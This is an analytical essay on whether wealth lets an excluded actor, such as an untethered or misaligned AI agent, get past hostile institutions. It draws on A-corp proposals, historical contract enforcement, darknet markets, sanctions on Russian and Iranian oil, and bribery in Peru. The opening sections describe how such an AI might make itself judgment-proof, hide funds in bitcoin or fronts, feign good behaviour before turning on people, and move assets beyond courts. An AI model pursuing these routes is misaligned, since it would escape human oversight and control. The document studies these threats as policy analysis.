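The value of an agent's registered assets affects whether it can expect to profit from theft. Suppose an agent can steal $50,000 with an even chance of getting caught, in which case it must return the money and forfeit its registered assets. If it has $20,000 registered, its expected gain is $25,000 and its expected loss is $10,000, so it profits on average. With $200,000 registered, its expected loss rises to $100,000, which is more than it can expect to gain. Economists call an actor with too little to lose "judgment-proof". An agent could make itself judgment-proof on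 purpose by keeping most of its money in bitcoin or spreading it over many legal identities.

Pearson points out another problem with requiring capital before registration. An agent that can pay has usually already earned the money outside the system, so it might see little reason to register. Pearson answers that "wealth held outside the system is, in many ways, trapped", because its holder can't safely buy property, enforce contracts or use an intermediary. That is true of land and long contracts, but less true of computing power rented by the hour from a provider that doesn't check who its customers are. An agent could also pay a person to open accounts for it.

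Pearson concludes that forfeitable assets might make a mostly well-behaved agent more cautious but would probably not deter a malicious one. This seems right, and it limits what the scheme can do about a misaligned AI. An A-corp also needs a human owner. An untethered agent by definition has none, so it could register only by lying or by finding someone to pose as its owner.

### The objection that ownership helps AIs accumulate

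If AIs can own property, a misaligned one could behave perfectly for years, legally build up a large fortune and turn against people only when it expected to win. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, by less visible means. An A-corp would make the AI's wealth visible, so a court could confiscate it. The AI would also have more to lose by breaking the law, and other A-corps that profited from trade would have a reason to help stop it.

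The reply is strongest while the wealth remains in registered assets. Suppose a misaligned AI could steal $300,000 in bitcoin and keep all of it, or earn $10 million legally through an A-corp. If a court freezes the A-corp in time, the AI ends up with less than it would have by stealing. But if it has already moved more than 3% of the $10 million beyond the court's reach, it ends up with more. Registration would show officials what the A-corp owned but not what it intended, and its purchases might look much like those of any growing company.

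Even without a sudden betrayal, AIs might gradually earn more until they controlled most of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the gains from automation will go to somebody in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Humans would still have the vote and could bar AIs from critical industries. Pearson is more worried, because a system that rewards acquiring money may give the most power to the agents that want it most.

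The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AIs to outcompete people economically, which would leave humanity dependent on existing property and tax law for its share of the future. He therefore wants AIs to have a stake in that law. He argues that American workers pay for strangers' pensions because paying is easier than becoming outlaws, and that AIs might accept taxes for the same reason. A reader objected in a comment on his post that groups which lose their economic power rarely keep their political power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example. If that happened to humans, the legal right to confiscate an A-corp's assets would still exist, but the owners of most of the economy's wealth might decide whether anyone used it.

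## Can contracts be enforced without courts?

In most trades, one side has to perform first. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) explains that the seller may then keep the money and send nothing, or the buyer may keep the goods and not pay. A fugitive buying bread over the counter avoids this problem because he pays as he takes the bread. But if he orders an oven that takes three months to build, he can't sue the maker for keeping his deposit, so he has to give the maker some other reason to deliver.

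### The repeated-dealing condition

Without courts, people usually keep contracts to protect future business, which also gives a front a reason not to steal. Suppose a supplier sells a holder parts for 50 each year, paid in advance, and the parts cost him 45. If he delivers, he makes a profit, v, of 5. If he keeps the money and delivers nothing, he is better off that year by a one-time gain, g, of 45, but he loses all later sales to the holder.

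Let δ be the weight he gives to next year's profit compared with this year's. His future profits are then worth vδ + vδ² + vδ³ and so on, which adds up to vδ / (1 − δ). He stays honest if

g ≤ vδ / (1 − δ)

When δ is 0.9, his future profits are worth 45, just enough to keep him honest. When δ is 0.5, they are worth only 5, so he gains more by stealing.

The weight δ depends on the chance that a trader survives as well as on patience. Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, lecture notes on the models in his book *Lawlessness and Economics*, writes the future as v / r, where r is an interest rate that includes the risk that a trader won't survive. A supplier with a δ of 0.9 for ordinary customers would have one of about 0.5 for a customer with a 44% chance of being caught before the next order. The same danger makes the holder a bad credit risk, because he has little reason to pay this year's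 bills if he expects to be in prison next year. He therefore has to pay first, and his suppliers, like his fronts, have less reason to be honest with him.

The supplier is also harder to trust if he has other buyers. If he could sell the same parts to somebody else at a profit of 4, cheating the holder would cost him only 1 a year, and with δ at 0.9 the holder could trust him with only 9. The holder has few other suppliers, so he has far more to lose from a quarrel than the supplier does. The holder can make honesty more attractive by paying above the market price, which is one source of the exclusion premium.

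### The Maghribi traders

A supplier also has more reason to be honest if cheating one customer would drive away the others. The economic historian Avner Greif used this idea to explain how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, did business across the eleventh-century Mediterranean. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them, report a lower price and keep the difference. Greif argued that the merchants formed a coalition whose members hired only one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member.

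Suppose an agent earns 5 a year from each of ten merchants and δ is 0.5. One merchant's future business is worth 5 to him, but the business of all ten is worth 50, so the threat of losing it all is enough to deter a theft of 45. The group could even protect a member who was about to disappear, since an agent who robbed him would still lose the other nine merchants' business.

Such enforcement would not protect someone the group had rejected. Under the coalition's rules as Greif described them, an agent who cheated a known cheat had done nothing wrong, which left the known cheat in much the same position as a medieval outlaw.

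The evidence comes mainly from letters that the Maghribi traders left in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. One of Greif's examples is Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, whom other traders accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) quotes Abūn's complaints that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody in the region would partner with him.

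Edwards and Ogilvie deny that any such coalition existed. They point out that Maghribis registered partnerships in Jewish courts, took debts before Muslim judges and often went into business with Muslims, whom the coalition could not have disciplined. News also travelled too slowly for prompt punishment. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders didn't always believe the news, either. One merchant in Palermo took a partner despite what people said about the man, and seems to have regretted it.

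Greif replied that the studies his critics cited contained only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. His earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, found that less than 1% of the documents' content concerned legal activity. He accepts that the traders used courts but thinks they relied mainly on reputation to control agents abroad.

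The two sides are now somewhat closer than their language suggests. In the later version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally. In *Making Reputation Work*, the historian Goldberg (2011) also gives group reputation a role, though a different one from Greif's. She has found no evidence that the merchants ever excluded an established member.

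Neither the few lawsuits nor the lack of expulsions settles the dispute, because people seldom have to carry out a threat that works. If the Maghribis kept their agents honest partly because they could go to court, their success is weaker evidence of how an excluded holder would manage without one.

### A club for diamond dealers

The New York Diamond Dealers Club is a better-documented case. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes a club of 2,000 members who could make a binding deal with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". Many gave buyers 30 or 60 days' credit, roughly the time needed to cut the stones.

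Members of the diamond dealers' club had to bring their disputes to the club instead of suing. About 150 disputes arose each year, and the parties settled an estimated 85% of them in a compulsory conciliation meeting. If a member lost an arbitration and did not comply within ten working days, the club posted his picture on the wall and informed the world's other diamond exchanges, which had agreed to enforce its judgments. A rabbinical court could also threaten an Orthodox dealer with exclusion from the Jewish community.

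The club suspended members more often than it expelled them. A suspended dealer still hoped to return, whereas an expelled one had little left to lose and might sue the club.

New York's courts could confirm the club's awards, and a member who forced his opponent to seek a court order owed an extra 15% for legal costs. Winners seldom needed such an order, partly because a public court case would have ruined the loser's reputation.

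An excluded holder would have had trouble joining. The club posted each applicant's picture for ten days so that members could object, and then kept him on probation for two years. An out-of-town dealer could trade there as a guest, but only if a member introduced him and guaranteed his debts. The member could charge 1% of every transaction for this, and he could charge so little only because he expected the guest to pay. When dealers knew little about a buyer, they preferred to exchange stones and money on the spot, so the holder could have bought diamonds by paying immediately but not on credit.

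Even this system has weakened. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman, 2017) reports that diamond merchants trust each other less and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

### Hiring a mafioso

People who belong to no such group may hire someone to keep the other side honest. In his 1993 book *The Sicilian Mafia*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta recounts what a cattle breeder told him about selling to a butcher. Each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a mafioso named Peppe a share of the deal to make sure neither did.

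*On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit, 2003) models this arrangement. The breeder and the butcher may never meet again, but both expect to need Peppe again, so each has a reason to keep his good opinion. Peppe can sell customers information about whether a trading partner has cheated before, or he can punish cheats himself.

Suppose two honest traders each gain 10 from a deal. If both cheat, each gains 2, while someone who cheats an honest partner gains 20. If Peppe sells information, he must earn enough from each customer to refuse a bribe from the other side, so in Dixit's model his fee must be at least r × (20 − 10). He can charge at most (10 − 2) − r × (20 − 10), because his customers must keep enough of the profit to make their own honesty worthwhile.

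With r at 0.1, any fee between 1 and 7 works. With r at 0.5, he needs a fee of at least 5 to stay honest but can charge no more than 3, so the arrangement fails. Since r rises with the risk of death, Dixit concludes that private enforcement is harder to sustain when rival mafias are killing each other.

As an enforcer, Peppe can charge up to 10, the whole profit from an honest deal. Without him, two traders would cheat each other and still gain 2 each. But once everyone else has paid for his protection, a trader who refuses to pay can't cheat a protected partner and can only stay out of the market. The traders may therefore end up worse off than if Peppe had never set up in business, and none of them can avoid this by refusing alone.

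This service is expensive for anyone and dangerous for a rich fugitive. A mafioso strong enough to make a supplier deliver is probably strong enough to take the fugitive's money, and the fugitive can't call the police. Peppe's reputation protects the fugitive only if other customers would mind the theft. They may not, if they think Peppe would treat them differently from an outsider.

### Escrow on darknet markets

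Darknet markets, websites that conceal where their users and operators are, let strangers trade without a mafioso or a club to enforce the deal. Many hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the order arrives or the operator settles any dispute. Buyers also rate sellers, and a seller with poor ratings loses future orders.

Enforcement without courts seems to work fairly well for small purchases. Nicolas Christin, a computer scientist who collected buyers' ratings from the drug market Silk Road in 2012, found that about 98% were positive. That would be hard to explain if most sellers had been stealing from their customers. The share of bad ratings may still differ from the fraud rate, because buyers may not have rated every order and sellers could try to invent good reviews.

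Escrow makes buyers depend less on the seller's honesty and more on the operator's, since the operator can close the site and keep the deposits, which is known as an exit scam. Suppose a market handles $10 million of orders a month, charges a 5% fee and holds $5 million in escrow. If the operator is patient and expects to stay in business for five years, his future fees are worth about $30 million to him, so he has good reason to remain honest. If he expects the police to catch him within six months, those fees are worth at most $3 million, and he gains more by taking the $5 million and disappearing.

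Several operators of darknet markets have stolen their users' money. Evolution's operators vanished in March 2015 with about $12 million of users' bitcoin. Incognito's operator, Rui-Siang Lin, took at least $1 million in deposits in March 2024, then threatened to publish users' records unless they paid him. An American court sentenced him to 30 years in prison in February 2026. Abacus, another large market, went offline in July 2025, and analysts at TRM Labs thought this was probably an exit scam.

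Police closed other markets before their operators could leave. The FBI shut down Silk Road in 2013, less than three years after it opened. Hydra, a Russian-language market with sales of more than €1 billion in 2020, lasted about seven years before German police seized its servers in April 2022. European police closed Archetyp in June 2025, after five years and at least €250 million in sales. When a market closes, a buyer waiting for a package may lose one payment, but a buyer halfway through a three-year contract would lose the only arbitrator who could make the seller finish it.

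### Why size weakens private enforcement

A village can punish a cheat because everyone soon hears about him. Dixit shows how quickly this can change with a simple formula. If any two people in a group of n know each other with probability p, the chance that two given people share at least one acquaintance is

1 − (1 − p²)^(n − 2)

Suppose everyone knows about 100 others. In a group of 1,000, the probability p that any two people know each other is 0.1, and two people almost certainly have an acquaintance in common. In a group of 100,000, p is 0.001 and the chance of a common acquaintance is only about 10%. A merchant who cheats a customer in the larger group can usually find another customer who shares no acquaintances with the first.

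A second model in *Lawlessness and Economics* adds distance. Dixit places traders around a circle and assumes that they mostly meet their neighbours, that news fades as it travels, and that trade with distant people is more profitable. In a small circle, fear of a bad reputation can keep everyone honest. Beyond a critical size, traders can safely cheat distant partners, and for plausible numbers the distance over which people stay honest shrinks as the circle grows. State courts become worth their cost only in a still larger community, so medium-sized groups may fare worst.

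Real networks are less random than the formula assumes. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019) argues that the Maghribis could have policed trade over long distances because traders in each port knew one another well and a few links between ports carried the important news. Her account doesn't require a formal coalition or a small community. An excluded holder would still need someone in one of those ports to vouch for him, and the same links could carry news that he was a fugitive.

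Public ratings solve much of the problem in Dixit's models, because a buyer can read about a seller's past without knowing any of his customers. That is probably why darknet markets can serve hundreds of thousands of strangers. But a larger market also attracts more police attention and holds more deposits for its operator to steal.

### Groceries, parts and power stations

A holder without courts can make many purchases safer by splitting them into smaller orders. A supplier who would steal a yearly payment of 50 when δ is 0.5 may be reliable if the holder orders a twelfth as much each month. He then gains only 3.75 by stealing. Since the next order is only a month away, his monthly δ is about 0.94, and his future profits from the holder are worth about 7. This approach suits small standard goods well, because if a delivery doesn't arrive, the holder loses only a month's money and can buy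 the same parts from somebody else.

A factory is much harder to buy this way, because a twelfth of a factory doesn't make a twelfth of the goods. The holder can pay in stages, but a builder who has finished three quarters of the work can demand more money before he completes the rest. The builder, in turn, may order machinery that only this customer can use, then have to sell it for scrap if the authorities arrest the customer. Each would normally rely on a court to hold the other to the contract.

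A factory owner who pays for electricity monthly risks only one payment at a time, but if the utility cuts him off, he may have to shut a plant that cost hundreds of times his monthly bill. A diamond club or a mafioso probably couldn't help him much, because the utility depends on the state for its licence and has more to lose by defying the regulator than by defying either of them. He might do better to buy generators and fuel for cash. His electricity would probably cost more, but he would not have to rely on anyone to keep a promise for years.

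## How much worse are the prices for an excluded holder?

A factory owner who wants to buy generators for cash still needs a dealer willing to sell to him. A dealer who risks punishment for the sale can charge more instead of refusing.

The baker earns 2 on a sale and has a 2% chance of being caught and fined 500. The fine costs him 10 on average, so he still profits if the fugitive pays more than 8 extra. Exclusion therefore usually changes prices before it stops trade.

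### The lowest premium a seller will accept

Suppose a seller could sell the same goods to somebody else at the market price. He gains by dealing with an excluded holder only if the exclusion premium, p, is at least

p = m + qF

Here m is the extra cost of handling the sale, such as a longer route or a payment that avoids the banks, q is the chance that the authorities catch him, and F is the penalty. Both m and F are measured relative to the sale's value at the market price. If m is 5%, q is 2% and F is 10 (a penalty of ten times that value), the premium is 5% + 2% × 10 = 25%.

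The same reasoning applies when the holder sells. A buyer with the same costs and risks would offer him 75 for goods worth 100, a liquidation discount of 25%. A holder who sells at 75 and then buys at 125 keeps 60% of his purchasing power.

Sellers with the most to lose drop out first, because for them F may be thousands of times the value of the sale. Trade then moves to sellers with less to lose. China's state-owned refiners have largely avoided buying Iranian oil directly since the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, according to MarineLink's *Prices for Iranian Oil Stranded at Sea Surge*. Small independent refiners, known as teapots, buy most of it.

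A fixed penalty also matters less on a large sale. A fine of 10,000 is ten times a sale of 1,000 but a tenth of a sale of 100,000. This helps a rich holder, although officials are more likely to notice the larger sale.

The formula gives the lowest price a seller will accept, and the holder may pay much more. Suppose he would pay up to 200 for a part that costs others 100. If several dealers will supply him, competition should bring the price down to about 125. A lone dealer can ask for almost 200. Three intermediaries in sequence, each adding 25%, would also raise the price to about 195.

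### The discount on Russian oil

Oil is a good test of these ideas because the price of Brent, the North Sea benchmark, is roughly what similar oil is worth when nobody is avoiding the seller. Urals, Russia's main export blend, usually sold for about $2 a barrel less than Brent in calmer times, according to bne IntelliNews' *How oil price discounts became a barometer of the sanction's effectiveness*. The discount was $3.82 three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and then widened to about $30.

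Much of this discount had little to do with the risk of punishment. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024), in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, estimate that the discount was $32 larger in March 2023 than in January 2022. They attribute about $15 of the increase to the cost of longer voyages, because Russia was sending India oil that had previously gone to Europe, and the other $17 to the bargaining power of Indian buyers. The $17 figure comes from a model of the oil market, and their direct evidence of Indian bargaining power is tentative.

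In the formula, the cost of the longer voyages is part of m. The risk term, qF, was probably small, because India had not joined the embargo and its refiners could buy Russian oil legally. If Kilian and colleagues are right, more than half of the increase was money buyers could extract because Russia had few other customers.

Prices at Russia's Pacific ports support this explanation. *Russian Oil Exports Under International Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2023) found that the main Pacific blend, ESPO, stayed about $11 to $12 below Brent in early 2023, while the discount on Urals reached about $40. China kept buying from the Pacific ports after the war began, while the Baltic ports lost their European customers. The difference also reflects distance, because the voyage from the Baltic to India is much longer than the one from Russia's Pacific coast to China.

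Russian oil kept flowing partly because Russia's opponents wanted it to. The European Union had planned to stop its shippers and insurers from handling any Russian oil. American officials feared that this would cause a global shortage, so the G7 countries let Western firms carry the oil if it sold for no more than $60 a barrel. A coalition less worried about a shortage of what the holder was selling could have been much stricter.

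In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, which made buying their oil riskier. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Oil Discounts to China Cost Billions Despite Price Surge, Study Finds* (2026) reports an analysis of Chinese customs data by the Gaidar Institute, a Russian research centre. Russian crude sold in China at an average of 8.3% below competing supplies in the last quarter of 2025. The discounts to China totalled $2.2 billion in 2025, compared with $1.45 billion in 2024 and $4.44 billion in 2022.

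*The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that the measures against the two companies also reduced export volumes. That would be a change from the 2023–2025 period, when volumes held fairly steady and Russian oil sold for an average of $14 a barrel below the North Sea benchmark.

The longer-term effect of these sanctions is hard to measure because war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026. According to Interfax's *Российская нефть в ноябре дешевеет на всех направлениях*, the price Russia uses to calculate its oil extraction tax was $40.95 a barrel in January. It had risen to $94.87 by April.

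### Port prices and delivered prices

Estimates of the discount depend heavily on where the price is measured. Kommersant's *Конкуренция разогнала дисконты* gives figures from the price agency Argus for the week to 6 November 2026.

| Where the buyer receives the Urals crude | Price per barrel | Compared with Brent |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic ports | $65.63 | $31 below |
| Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea | $63.63 | $33 below |
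| West coast of India | $94.38 | $2.25 below |
| Shandong, China | $114.69 | $18 above |

(The Chinese figure uses Brent futures for February, while the others use the price of physical cargoes.)

Russian oil sold at a discount of about 32% in the Baltic but only about 2% in India. Shipping accounts for almost all of the difference, because sending oil by tanker from the Baltic port of Primorsk cost $28.60 to $32.70 a barrel, depending on the destination. The port price is the better guide to what Russian exporters received. The small discount on delivered oil suggests that Indian refiners were hardly reluctant to buy it.

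Even the port discount reflects more than exclusion. Iraq, which was not under sanctions, offered oil for loading in December at $29.20 to $33 below its benchmarks, according to Business Today's *Hormuz blockade no bar*. Its buyers had to send ships through the Strait of Hormuz during a war. Reuters' *Urals Prices Fall to Lowest in Six Weeks at Russian Ports* (2026) likewise mentions scarce tankers and extreme war risks in the Black Sea and the Red Sea.

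Some of the shipping money may also return to Russia. The state company Sovcomflot controls about 30% of the tankers that carry Russian oil outside the price cap, and some researchers have suggested that Russian firms recover lost revenue by overcharging for transport. Kilian and colleagues see no direct evidence of this. But in November 2026, Baltic oil sold in China for nearly $115 a barrel, although its cost including freight would have been only about $98. Someone earned up to $16 a barrel for insurance, financing and risk, or as profit, but the published prices don't show who.

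The month chosen for the benchmark price can matter as much as the location. The average price in the customs data for December 2022 was $73.70, which was $7.20 below Brent's December price and $17.37 below its November price. VoxEU reported a discount of about $7, while Hilgenstock and colleagues reported the larger figure. They used the November price because cargoes seemed to reflect market prices from about a month earlier.

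Revenue can be high even when the discount is wide. According to The Insider's *Скидки на российскую нефть достигли максимума с 2023 года*, Russia earned €449 million a day from crude exports in October 2026, the most since June 2022. The port discount at Primorsk averaged $23.65 that month, but the war had raised the price of all oil.

### Iranian oil sold to China

China takes about 90% of Iran's oil exports, often relabelled as Malaysian. Iran therefore depends on one country, but many small Chinese refiners compete for its oil. Before the war, Iranian Light sold for about $10 a barrel less than Brent, a discount of around 14%. The table shows how quickly the discount changed in 2026.

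| Date in 2026 | Iranian Light compared with Brent | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | $10 below | Regular exports under sanctions |
| April | $1.50 to $2 above | Strait of Hormuz mostly closed, sanctions temporarily waived |
| June | $2.50 to $5 below | Exports resuming after an interim peace deal |
| July | $2 to $3 below | Cheaper Gulf oil available |

Business Standard's *China's independent refiners buy Iran oil at premiums to Brent* (2026) reports that Iranian oil sold at a premium to Brent in April for the first time in years. The cargoes were already floating near China when other oil was hard to get. Sellers cut their prices in June once millions more barrels were on the way, according to Business Standard's *Iranian crude prices slashed as more shipments exit Strait of Hormuz*.

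In July, Iranian sellers asked more than their competitors. MarineLink reports that oil from Iraq, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates sold at $5 to $8 below Brent, while Iranian sellers would accept discounts of only $2 to $3. But few refiners were buying Iranian oil. China's imports of it fell to 556,000 barrels a day early that month, the lowest since January 2023. Iran was struggling to sell its oil, although the discount alone would suggest that it was being treated better than before the war.

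The United States reimposed its naval blockade on 13 July. Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* that by late August, Chinese buyers were getting fewer offers and prices had jumped. By November, the blockade had almost completely cut off deliveries, according to Bloomberg's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil*, so the higher prices were of little use to Iran.

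### What Russia pays for imports

The evidence on purchases comes mainly from trade records, which show the value and quantity of goods in each category. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) compared changes in the prices Russia paid after February 2022 with changes for other importers of the same products from the same countries. The prices Russia paid rose by an extra 13% on average. For strategic goods, which are those its weapons industry most needs, prices from countries that had not imposed sanctions rose by 122%.

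Emlinger and Lefebvre conclude that suppliers were mainly taking larger profits from Russia because many of their competitors had left. This fits Russian imports as a whole, but for the strategic goods, their estimates imply that exporters raised their own prices by about 45%, while the ratio of the price at the Russian border to the exporter's price rose by 53%. Transport and insurance, perhaps along with middlemen's fees, contributed slightly more to the increase than the exporters did.

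The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies found that the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Russia's prices were therefore about 72% higher than if they had risen by only 9%. Simola, an economist at the institute, gives a range of 40 to 60% in her review of the research, but she compares sanctioned Chinese goods with other products rather than with sales to other countries.

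Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found a much larger premium on 50 types of war-critical goods. By 2025, Russia was paying China about 300% more for them than China's other customers paid. But Russia's premium over world prices, counting all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war.

These results are compatible because China can charge its other customers well below the world average price. Suppose China sells a part to others for 30 when the world average is 100. If Russia pays 120, it pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 20% more than the world average. Russia also gets some goods from other suppliers at a small premium or a discount.

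The 300% figure needs some care, since Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, possibly because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they treat extreme prices and combine different products, and they make no claim about what caused the premium.

Combining the discounts and premiums shows roughly what Russia's oil could buy. In March 2023, Russian crude sold for about 28% less than Brent had a month earlier. With a 13% premium on ordinary imports, oil worth 100 at the Brent price would have bought goods worth about 64. With a 122% premium on strategic goods, it would have bought only about 32. Even these figures may be too high. Simola reports that buyers' payments for much of Russia's exports have been stuck as trade credit that Russia can't use to pay its foreign bills.

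### Nvidia servers in China

The United States bans the export of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese firms that want them have relied on smugglers. The Next Web (2026) cites a Reuters report from 30 April that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China, about 82% more than the American list price of about $550,000. In late 2025 the Chinese price had been around 4 million yuan, about 4% above the American list price at the same exchange rate.

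TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports later Financial Times interviews with Chinese chip traders, who gave a price of more than 8 million yuan. The premium is 175% over TechSpot's American price of around $400,000 but 100% over Reuters' figure of $550,000, so its exact size is quite uncertain. Reuters relied on four unnamed sources and the Financial Times on traders, and neither had a public record of completed sales to check. Their agreement that prices roughly doubled within months is more reliable.

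The increase followed a crackdown on smuggling, including the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. If the penalty were ten times the price of a server and nothing else had changed, the chance of getting caught would have had to rise by about 8 percentage points to raise the premium from 4% to 82%. But the crackdown also reduced supply while demand was growing, so dealers who still had servers could charge more regardless of the risk they had taken. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* adds that many firms avoid holding the servers on their own books, for fear of American sanctions. Any that use fronts instead would pay the fronts' fees on top of the market price.

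### Goods that come late, in worse versions or not at all

An average premium covers only goods that somebody managed to buy. If a machine needs ten parts and the holder can get only nine of them, each at a 50% premium, the average premium on his purchases is 50%, but he can't build the machine.

Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the total value of Russia's imports of war-critical goods fell by more than half and stayed low for an extended period, even though Russia needed more of them. If the total value fell by half while average prices rose by 25%, Russia was importing only about 40% as many goods as before.

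Emlinger and Lefebvre are more optimistic about Russia's ability to find substitutes. By their measure, suppliers in countries that had not imposed sanctions had replaced the full lost volume in 73% of strategic product categories by 2023. But a category can recover by volume while its most advanced products remain unavailable. The two studies also use different data and periods. In a review, Simola takes the more pessimistic view that Russia has not fully replaced its lost imports for most products.

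Quality is harder to measure. Before the invasion, Russian imports from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost 78% more than imports in the same categories from elsewhere, which suggests that many of the replacements are worse. Russian companies have often said so in surveys. If a replacement bearing costs 50% more and lasts half as long, the company pays three times as much per hour of use, so the real premium is 200%.

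Chinese AI companies have also had to settle for older equipment. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers built around the five-year-old A100 chip roughly tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Some firms were modifying gaming cards to run AI software. China's own customs service had worsened the shortage by delaying chips that firms could buy legally.

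Delay adds a cost that the discount per barrel doesn't include. In June 2026 about 121 million barrels of Iranian oil were sitting on tankers, equal to about eight weeks of exports at February's rate. The ships were unavailable for other cargo, and Iran had to wait for its money.

### From states to private holders

A private holder could get better or worse prices than a state. His main advantage is that he is harder to notice. Analysts can track a tanker from a Russian port to India, but a man who buys a generator for cash under a false name may look like any other customer. The dealer then has no reason to charge him a premium for the risk.

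The holder is probably in a worse position than Russia or Iran if the dealer knows who he is. India and China never joined the embargo on Russian oil, so their refiners could buy it without breaking their own laws. A fugitive wanted everywhere has no such country to turn to. Someone who helps him may also go to prison, and few people would risk that for a 25% premium.

Size helps a state as well. Shipowners have moved hundreds of tankers into the Russian trade because it offers years of business. A private holder with $10 million to spend can't get people to build a supply network for him, so he has to use existing intermediaries. If only one of them can get what he needs, he will pay closer to the 200 charged by a lone dealer than to 125.

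Russia is also difficult to rob. A refiner who took its oil without paying would lose access to future cargoes and might face retaliation against any property it had in Russia. A fugitive often can't punish a thief at all. If one dealer in five takes his money and disappears, he spends about 156 on average for each generator he receives at an asking price of 125. Russia and Iran can also make some goods at home when foreign sellers charge too much, because they have factories, workers and land. The fugitive would have to pay for all of these first.

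## Can a hostile institution's members be bought?

Dealers who sell to a fugitive charge extra because an official might catch them. The fugitive may do better to bribe the official. In the earlier example, 20 points of the seller's 25% premium covered the risk of punishment. If a bribed inspector halves the seller's chance of getting caught, the premium can fall to 15%. On $1 million of purchases, that saves the fugitive $100,000, so he gains from any smaller bribe as long as dealers know about the inspector and pass on the saving.

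The possibility of bribing employees is a serious objection to the argument that wealth fails against hostile institutions. A bank or a ministry can refuse a wealthy person, but it acts through employees who don't face the same risks as their employer. A bank that risks €20 million by serving a sanctioned customer will close his account. A clerk who quietly lets one payment through risks his job and perhaps prison, but not €20 million. If he would take those risks for €30,000 and the payment is worth €100,000 to the customer, they can make a deal.

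### Montesinos's price list

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of newspapers and television channels. He kept unusually good records, demanding receipts and videotaping people as they took his money. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records, along with contracts and testimony, to work out how much he paid. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

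| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest private channels | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of them. Senior judges mostly received two or three times their official salaries. A member of Congress officially earned about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. One congresswoman bargained for three weeks and got $50,000 a month.

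These bribes came to about $3.5 million a month, or $42 million a year. At those prices, someone with a billion dollars could have paid Peru's politicians, judges and television channels for more than 20 years.

But Montesinos was hardly an excluded holder. Much of his money came from the state, and he could also offer promotions or a favourable court ruling. By 1997 the government had moved 73% of judges into provisional posts from which it could dismiss them. A judge who may lose her job for refusing will probably accept a smaller bribe than one whose job is safe. An outsider would therefore have had to pay more, though the records don't show how much more.

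### Why television cost most

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and five more to stay in their own parties as informants. He had 69 opposition members to choose from, so he could pass over anyone who asked too much. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges.

He could not pass over a popular television channel in the same way. Even if he bought all the others, a single independent channel could tell viewers what they were hiding, so each owner could demand a large share of what control was worth to him. McMillan and Zoido add that television was the greater threat because it could bring people out against the government together. Someone who knows about a scandal may stay at home if he thinks his neighbours don't know, but a broadcast tells them all at once.

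The owners were also richer than the judges and politicians, so a few thousand dollars may not have impressed them. But the channels had heavy debts, which should have made their owners easier to buy.

Punishing an owner also caused the government trouble. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had turned down an offer of $19 million to give the government a veto over his news programmes. When the channel reported on the secret police and on Montesinos's income, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, which disqualified him from owning a channel. A compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who sided with Montesinos. The government got its propaganda, but it faced demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

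Montesinos left one private channel unbribed. Channel N was a cable service with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and he may have thought it too small to matter. Its owners also published *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper whose reputation they may have valued too highly to risk for a bribe.

### How one tape ended the scheme

Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape that showed him paying $15,000 to an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri. Two other congressmen obtained it, and one played it at a press conference on 14 September 2000. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down. But Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, activists put up large screens in the streets, and the channels he had bought soon broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

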